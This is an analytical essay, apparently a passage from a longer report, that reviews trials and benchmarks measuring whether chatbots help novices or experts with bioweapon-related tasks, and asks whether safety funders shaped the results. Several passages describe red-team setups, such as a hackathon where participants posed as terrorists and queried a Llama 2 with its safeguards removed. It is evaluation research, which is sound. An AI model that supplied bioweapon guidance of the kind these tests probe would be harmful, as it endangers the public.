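RAND's exercise covered only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

They recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. The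 models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than in RAND's exercise.

The participants worked on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody made anything dangerous. They told the participants what to achieve but not how, and staff could not give technical help. The list of supplies included irrelevant materials, so participants also had to choose the right ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

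Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%; p = 0.759). The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Ratio, AI to internet only | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.329 |
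| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among the 128 participants who kept up their attendance, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner on average. These results deserve some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the added chance of finding a significant difference by luck.

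After seeing how few people had completed the tasks, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 85.5%. Because they had not planned this analysis, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

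They also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Still, the stages and the combined model both suggest a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and making progress.

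The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. Chatbots gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

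Participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells than those who used it less. AI may still have helped them, since people may use a chatbot more when they are struggling. Hong and colleagues also acknowledged that participants with more skill at prompting the models might have benefited more, although everyone had received four hours of training beforehand.

### Why the trial could miss a doubling

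Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which would have given them a 90% chance of finding a significant difference with about 75 people in each group. Subject experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but they also expected AI to more than double the chance of success.

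Only nine people completed the core tasks, which left the trial underpowered. It had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

The trial's designers expected AI to raise the success rate by 21.6 percentage points. The results rule out an increase that large, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The expected increase would also have slightly more than doubled the success rate, and the results do not rule out a doubling from a much lower starting rate, because the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62. AI did not enable large numbers of beginners to do this work within eight weeks, but it may have substantially increased a small chance of success.

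The result will also become outdated. Hong and colleagues warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because AI tools built for biology were improving and people were getting better at using chatbots. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, or a laboratory trial of AI uplift among trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

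### What the trial shows about its funders

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. This is mixed funding, since the Forum is the AI developers' joint body. Hong and colleagues do not report how much each funder gave. They consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff from SecureBio, RAND and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped design or run the trial.

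Several choices in this trial favoured a finding of uplift, the result that a worried funder would presumably have preferred. The researchers, who expected a large effect, chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, switched off the safety classifiers and added new models as they came out. They also used a one-sided test, which detects a benefit from AI more easily than the usual two-sided test but can never produce a significant finding that AI made people perform worse. A one-sided test was a reasonable choice for a study of danger.

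Other parts of the design made it hard to force that result. Hong and colleagues registered the trial, including its main outcome, before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers did replace the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers and, after the sessions had ended, lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. But they made both changes before they could compare the groups, so they could not have chosen them to help one side.

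The researchers then published the null result and put it ahead of the more favourable combined estimate in their summary. This is good evidence against the claim that funders dictate results. The trial's low power weakens this evidence less than it weakens the evidence about AI, because the researchers and funders knew about the null result, whatever caused it, and it was still published within six months of the last session.

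Sentinel Bio, a safety funder, helped to pay for the trial, a wet-lab study in which beginners had to turn a chatbot's advice into practical work. AI is less likely to appear helpful in wet-lab studies, so the trial is also evidence against the idea that a safety funder would avoid them.

Critics can fairly raise two objections. The trial was publicly registered and many people outside Active Site knew about it, so a funder would have struggled to bury the result. The Frontier Model Forum may also have welcomed a null result, since its members sell the models that the participants used. That explanation is as hard to test as any other based on developers' interests, but it means the trial is evidence about safety philanthropy mainly because Sentinel Bio helped fund it, and Sentinel Bio's share of the cost is unknown.

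The trial is much weaker evidence about whether funders select people who already agree with them. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to help, and they called for continuous testing of people using AI in laboratories, which a funder worried about biological risk could easily support.

### Esvelt's study and the product-development paper

The biologist Kevin Esvelt co-authored both of the uncontrolled SecureBio papers that 1a3orn criticised. In 2025 he published a small study with a comparison group, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He asked biologists who had graduate training but were unfamiliar with mirror bacteria to predict what would happen if someone released them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

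The biologists who used AI made slightly worse predictions than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them had accepted false statements from the model. RAND's teams also lost time checking model B's answers for errors, and chatbots gave Active Site's beginners wrong DNA sequences. In Esvelt's study, graduate training did not keep people from accepting such errors on a topic that was new to them. The study was small, so it is weak evidence about whether AI helps in general, and it tested prediction rather than planning or laboratory work.

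It is unknown who paid for the study. Open Philanthropy has given grants to SecureBio, but that does not show that it funded this work. The study is more useful as evidence about the researcher, who had warned that chatbots could spread dangerous knowledge and then published a comparison in which a chatbot did not help. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he would report only alarming results. However, the title of his paper suggests he expected models to get better at revealing new threats in stages, so a null result for one model was compatible with what he already believed.

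The remaining example is a paper suggested by a reader of 1a3orn's essay, which presents an argument but no experiment. It treats a biological weapon as a product that someone has to develop and test. It argues that the main obstacles are collecting real-world data on how an agent spreads and solving the practical problems of dispersing it. Neither AI nor advances in biotechnology would remove these obstacles, according to the paper, and restricting access to technology would do little to reduce the risk. This argument is close to 1a3orn's "Blocker Principle".

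According to the same reader, Open Philanthropy funded this paper, and 1a3orn had overlooked it. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for a direct challenge to the case for restricting AI, and the paper is evidence, like the Future of Humanity Institute's work, that the funder's money reached sceptics. But the reader's comment is the only source for this claim, so this report treats the paper's funder as unknown. Even a confirmed grant would show only that Open Philanthropy supported some sceptics, since it could still have given far more to people who shared its worries.

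## Which safety-funded work concluded that the risk is high?

Seven works published between 2023 and early 2026 present AI as a serious or growing biological danger, and critics of safety philanthropy can fairly cite them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supports, contributed to five. But only two of the seven have a confirmed safety funder, and neither measured uplift. One study did measure uplift and found a large effect, but its funder is unknown.

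### The classroom exercise and the hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the student exercise that 1a3orn criticised, which lasted an hour at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without scientific training worked in three groups of three or four. They asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned, and those reports are the paper's only data. The chatbots had named several dangerous viruses and explained in outline how scientists produce them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified such viruses, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

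Every group had chatbots, so the exercise could not measure uplift. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they reported may have come from there. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks in class. Nobody tried to use the information, so the exercise shows only that the chatbots supplied it.

Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their work was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments" and that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Yet they open their discussion by claiming that the results "demonstrate" that AI can worsen catastrophic biological risks. That is spin, because an hour of questioning chatbots without a control group cannot demonstrate it.

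Later that year, the same circle of researchers held a larger exercise, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). It was a hackathon with 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers told them to pose as terrorists who were open about their aims and to question two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download, for one to three hours. One version had its usual safeguards. In the other, those safeguards had been deliberately removed. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information needed to obtain the virus behind a historical pandemic.

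The safeguarded version almost always refused to help, while the other almost always tried to. All but one participant found the version without safeguards much more useful. Nobody obtained everything on the checklist, though one person came very close. The hackathon compared one chatbot with another, so it measured the effect of the safeguards. To measure uplift, Gopal and colleagues would have needed a control group with only the web. One of them later said the team had considered including such a group and decided against it.

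They anticipated the objection that all this information was already online and, like some of 1a3orn's readers, answered that chatbots make it easier to understand. The hackathon provides no estimate of how much easier. One reason for caution is that the chatbot invented facts and citations, and the participants lost considerable time as a result.

When participants failed to find something on the checklist, the researchers asked the unsafeguarded model themselves, and it could answer every time. They reported that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user recognised and ignored its errors. The participants had two to six times as long and did not get that far. People who already know what to ask and which answers to distrust evidently get much more help from a chatbot than beginners do.

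Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of the time "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which releasing them openly does more harm than good, but that future models would cross it. So their conclusion about the model they tested counts as open, and their warning is about future models. They also wrote that their results "demonstrate" that sufficiently capable future models will help people cause pandemics unless developers safeguard them properly, but a test of one model from 2023 cannot demonstrate this.

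Open Philanthropy paid for the hackathon, according to the paper's acknowledgements, which do not describe the funder's role. This is the clearest case of a safety funder paying for alarming work whose design could not have shown that AI adds nothing. Soice and colleagues named no funder for the classroom exercise, so it is not known who paid for it.

Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of both papers, had published a 2022 paper on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release pandemics. Open Philanthropy did not need to persuade him of the danger, which is what critics would expect if funders choose people who agree with them. He also had a stake in better screening of DNA orders, one of the remedies the classroom paper calls for. The paper cites SecureDNA, a screening project to which he belonged.

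Esvelt's later comparison, in which AI did not help biologists make predictions about mirror bacteria, had different funders. In the acknowledgements of *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he thanked the Aphorism Foundation and the MIT Media Lab for their support and said that the funders had no role in the study. It is unclear whether the Aphorism Foundation counts as safety philanthropy. Esvelt also disclosed that he had co-founded SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations.

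### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark SecureBio produced with the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. In many of them, the test-taker must work out what went wrong with an experiment.

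Each question on this test lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the correct ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used it and similar tests. Someone who guessed at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

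Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Their average score was 22.2%. The best model outperformed 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities.

The virologists could use the internet and still got most of the questions wrong, so the models' answers went beyond what a quick search would turn up. The first of 1a3orn's two tests was whether a chatbot can supply knowledge that people can't easily get elsewhere, and this result is better evidence that it can than either of the 2023 exercises.

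But the benchmark does not measure uplift, because no person uses the model. In a real laboratory, nobody provides a list of possible answers. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, recognise good advice and then carry it out. The test also relates only loosely to practical ability, since the average expert, who does this work for a living, got fewer than one question in four right. If people can be competent virologists with a low score, a high score is weak evidence that a model could make someone else competent. The headline in AI Frontiers, that AI is "disseminating" expert-level skills, goes well beyond a result about answering questions.

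### Novices with AI at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested how well people perform with the models, which the benchmark does not measure. They compared novices who had the internet and several leading models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biological questions and computer tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

The researchers used two separate groups. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer design and coding tasks. Each of them usually did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

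Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the body of the paper, however, they label that interval as an odds ratio's, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is closer to three and a half times. Either way, the uplift is large and statistically significant.

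| Task | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One part of a coding benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

The exception was long-form virology design, where the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suggest that this removed the AI group's advantage because nobody had to find it. If so, much of the models' value may come from finding and explaining sources, and they may add little for someone who already has the right one. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

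The multiple-choice results in the table come from only ten people, who cannot represent novices in general, although using each person as their own comparison removes differences in ability. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so ordinary beginners might gain less. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI when they shouldn't. It also gave them little reason to work hard at difficult questions without AI, which could have widened the gap. Their score of 5.1% without AI on the virology test is close to what guessing might achieve.

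The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time, according to Zhang and colleagues. The experts still scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The models usually did better alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% alone, almost twice as much as the novices who used them. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, was an exception, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people and AI can achieve more together on open-ended problems. But they also report that they stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it posted online in full, and this leak may explain the exception just as well.

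The data support a finding of uplift on written and computer tasks, but the paper's wording goes further in two places. The summary says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The results show only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written responses, which the researchers analysed partly with AI. The discussion also suggests that AI may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work. Participants did no laboratory work in the study, and the researchers call the effect on physical work an open question.

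The study's funder counts as unknown because the acknowledgements name none. Eight of the 19 authors worked during the study at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Seven worked at SecureBio, three at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at Oxford. The acknowledgements thank Scale AI's staff for countless hours of work, so the company at least gave help in kind. Open Philanthropy may have paid for SecureBio's share through a three-year grant it made in 2024, but the money may also have come from another source. Critics might call the study safety-funded and defenders might call it commercial, but neither can document it. Scale AI and SecureBio both carry out this sort of testing, so both also have an interest in demand for it.

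### RAND's two answers

RAND's 2024 exercise found that chatbots made no measurable difference to plans for an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a firmer conclusion from RAND, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Less than two years later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons and that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger.

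Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the belief that tacit knowledge protects the public because laboratory skill comes only from practice and a chatbot can't pass it on. They cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who set off a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from online sources. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a writer at the University of Virginia, reports that Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. From this and other cases, Brent and McKelvey list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

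The Breivik case supports only part of this argument, because he succeeded without a chatbot. If a determined amateur can master such work from the internet, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assume, but AI also has less to add. The case is evidence that the danger was already high before chatbots existed. To establish that AI raises the danger, Brent and McKelvey would need to show that other amateurs fail for lack of help that a chatbot can give. This is plausible, since Breivik's notes describe repeated troubleshooting that a chatbot might have shortened, but one success cannot prove it. They also chose him because he succeeded, and people who try and give up rarely leave a record.

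Describing a skill is also different from having it. According to the commentary, RAND's definition means that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. A model's accurate description of a step therefore shows that the step can be described, but not that a reader could perform it.

Brent and McKelvey questioned the models themselves and judged the answers. They tested no novices, did no laboratory work and made no comparison with ordinary search. The hackathon had already shown that this approach can mislead, because its organisers could get information from the model that most participants could not. The Active Site trial is the closest thing to a direct test of their argument, and it had a null result with newer models than theirs. But the trial was underpowered, and a committed attacker could keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

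Brent and McKelvey are more convincing when they criticise the reassuring assessments. For example, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, concluded that publicly available language models do not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access alone, but acknowledged that there was little theory or data on how better information affects all the later steps towards an attack. Conclusions that rest on this gap are weak, whether they are reassuring or alarming. In the first version of their paper, posted in June 2025, Brent and McKelvey asked for better benchmarks that also cover people who already have some skill, although they thought it might be too late for these to do much good.

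No one appears to have published a formal reply to Brent and McKelvey's paper. The University of Virginia commentary is sympathetic and deliberately leaves the methods and results aside. In August 2026, RAND itself released a report on ways to prevent AI-enabled attacks, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, came closest to a rebuttal when she said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." She did not mention the earlier paper and may have had different thresholds in mind, but her view of models in 2026 sounds calmer than their view of models from 2024.

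The two RAND papers could both be right if models improved enough between them, since the second assessed models about a year newer. They are also different kinds of publication. The 2024 study was a research report based on an experiment, while Brent and McKelvey wrote for a series that RAND reserves for perspectives on policy. Still, the disagreement suggests that RAND's donors and managers don't dictate its researchers' conclusions on this subject.

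Safety philanthropy may have supported the second paper. It came from RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND says that much of the centre's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", whereas most RAND research has government and other institutional sponsors. The centre began as a merger of two others, according to RAND's announcement. One of them was the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Open Philanthropy had supported. None of these records connects that support to this paper, so it is unknown who paid for the paper or what role the funder played.

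McKelvey had already made his concern public as a co-author of *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a comment in *Nature* by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024). The timing is consistent with selection, but it does not show whether his opinion or the donations came first, because Open Philanthropy had begun giving to RAND in 2023.

### A survey of experts and a roundtable

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

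Most of the respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which announced the survey, says that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Someone who expects a milestone in the 2030s may imagine that the AI which reaches it will also be far more capable in other ways, and might see much less danger if a less capable model reaches it early. The survey and the o3 result together therefore don't quite show that experts now think the risk is five times higher.

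Another of the survey's results suggests that the exact numbers deserve little weight. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is slightly lower than their forecast if AI scored highly on a written test, which is a far less direct danger. The difference may be noise, but it is hard to defend as a considered ranking. In the influenza scenario, the median fell back to 0.4% if AI developers protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that the risk could rise sharply and that ordinary precautions would remove most of the increase.

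Parry, Williams and colleagues tested some forecasters' accuracy in a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by surveying 77 people before the results of the Active Site trial were known. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 40% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks. The tournament forecasters predicted 16%, and the true figure was 5.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

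These answers show that the forecasters raise or lower their estimates in response to evidence. They also show that experts in the relevant science can badly overestimate how much a chatbot helps a beginner, which is a reason to discount the 2025 survey's higher figures. The institute published both the alarming forecasts and the correction. Its announcements do not name a funder for either survey.

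The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) has the best-documented funder of the seven works. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for the report and for the event it summarises, a discussion among more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. The institute was also a partner in the event. Its head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, wrote a paper on how to think about the risks, one of three that participants received beforehand. The institute therefore had a clear opportunity to shape the discussion.

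The resulting report is more cautious than the capture hypothesis would suggest. It contains no new measurements. Its first heading states that AI is lowering barriers and raising the ceiling on what skilled people can do, but the text below says only that AI "may" do so. Some participants thought that practical skill and unreliable data still hold people back. The report warns policymakers against overconfidence "in either direction", whether by assuming that impressive answers show real ability or that today's obstacles will last. Its conclusion about current models counts as open. The heading is mild spin, and the policy options, which include more money for research on AI and biology, would suit the funder.

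### Shared authors and missing funders

The table applies the classification rules to all seven works and adds SecureBio's part in each.

| Work | Payer | Funder's role | Measured result | SecureBio's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | Two of five authors |
| Gopal and colleagues | Safety philanthropy | Unknown | No comparison | Seven of nine authors |
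| Virology Capabilities Test | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | Co-produced it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Uplift | Seven of 19 authors |
| Brent and McKelvey | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | None known |
| Williams and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison | Collaborated on the virology test |
| Federation of American Scientists | Safety philanthropy | Had a say | No comparison | None known |

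Some researchers also worked on more than one of these studies. Emily Soice led the classroom exercise, ran the hackathon and co-authored the forecasting survey. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-authored both the survey and the study of novices. The survey measured how much a high score on SecureBio's test would worry experts, and SecureBio then helped to show that a model had achieved a high score. A reader who counts the five works as independent warnings will therefore overestimate how much evidence there is. 1a3orn found a similar problem when many citations led back to one exercise. The overlap is not improper, since few people work on the subject.

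The overlap fits the idea that funders influence the field by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy has helped to fund an organisation whose staff think the danger is serious, and those staff have produced or contributed to most of the alarming research here. The evidence lacks a comparison with researchers who don't have such support. A critic could make that comparison for the virology test and the computer tasks by having an unconnected team give the same questions to new participants.

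## What did AI developers find in their own models?

AI developers have also tested whether their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons. Each developer pays for its own studies, writes up the results and decides what to publish. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024. Anthropic has published most of the later ones in its system cards, documents released with a new model that describe its abilities and safety tests.

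### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had each taken at least one university biology course worked alone on five tasks covering the stages of a biological attack. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also took part in RAND's exercise, wrote the tasks. One of its experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

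PhDs with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than PhDs without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not save either group time. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the study still shows how a company handled an awkward result about its own product.

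PhDs appear to have gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but OpenAI gave the PhDs a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the PhDs'. The study therefore can't show whether the PhDs gained more because of their expertise or because of the missing safeguards.

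Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistics and made GPT-4 look safer than it was. OpenAI had applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when researchers run many, because some results would otherwise look significant by chance. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups, which make 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, a result would have needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. Marcus objected that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and so needed only one test. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone and without the correction.

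Marcus was right that the correction was too strict for the main question. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects even before OpenAI applied the correction. But his remedy works best if researchers choose accuracy as the main outcome before seeing the data, and OpenAI listed it as one of five measures. OpenAI also gave no p-value for total accuracy and did not specify whether the footnote referred to the PhDs, the students or both. The uncorrected result may have been barely significant.

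Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 PhDs with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time. He also noted that PhDs with GPT-4 did better by this standard on all five tasks, and compared this to winning five coin tosses in a row, a 1-in-32 chance. However, the same people did all five tasks, so the GPT-4 group could have led on every task just because it happened to include a few better biologists.

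OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to Marcus publicly, but it had already made part of his argument in its paper. It warned that standard statistics guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm. It also wrote that GPT-4 without safeguards "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", which is more worrying than the summary that reached the newspapers. Gizmodo read the study as an attempt to calm policymakers after President Biden's order on AI raised the issue of biological weapons.

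A company that wanted to reassure the public would have had reason to choose the strict correction, but less reason to publish the footnote or release the underlying data, as OpenAI did. Marcus himself thought the error was probably inadvertent. The measured result counts as mixed under the rules above because it depends on which test the reader accepts. Walsh pointed out that even a clear gain would have shown only that people found information more easily, since nobody tried to make anything.

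### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic had promised to apply stricter precautions, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons capable of causing mass casualties. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4, partly because of a trial it described in the model's system card.

In a trial run by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired eight to ten people for each group through the contracting firms Sepal AI and Mercor. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every plan contained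 at least one critical failure. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In an earlier trial, the uplift for Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was reasonable with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have been an uplift of 2.86 times, above the lower threshold.

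The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, made less sense because no model could have reached it once the control group had scored 25%. Even a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative test was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore show that a model was safe by Anthropic's standard or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was dangerous.

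Anthropic published each average with a margin of 11 or 13 percentage points but did not explain what the margin represents. The difference between Opus 4 and the control group is clearly statistically significant if the margin is the spread of individual scores, but borderline if it is the uncertainty in each average. Anthropic also did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether Deloitte's graders knew who had used Claude.

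The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model and reported a substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one automated virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as evidence for ASL-3, and 0.72 on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

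SecureBio, which is funded by Open Philanthropy, created or helped to create several of these tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Critics could see this as a way for Open Philanthropy to influence a company's decisions. The influence seems to have been limited here, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 precautions even though it also beat the experts' average on the virology test.

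Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, concluded in its June 2025 analysis *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting ASL-3 for Opus 4. It based this on the limits of the tests, which showed that a serious risk was plausible but would have to be harder to narrow the uncertainty. Anthropic has also called the decision precautionary. The ASL-3 announcement is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, and the trial is better evidence that the model helped people write plans.

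### The virology trials

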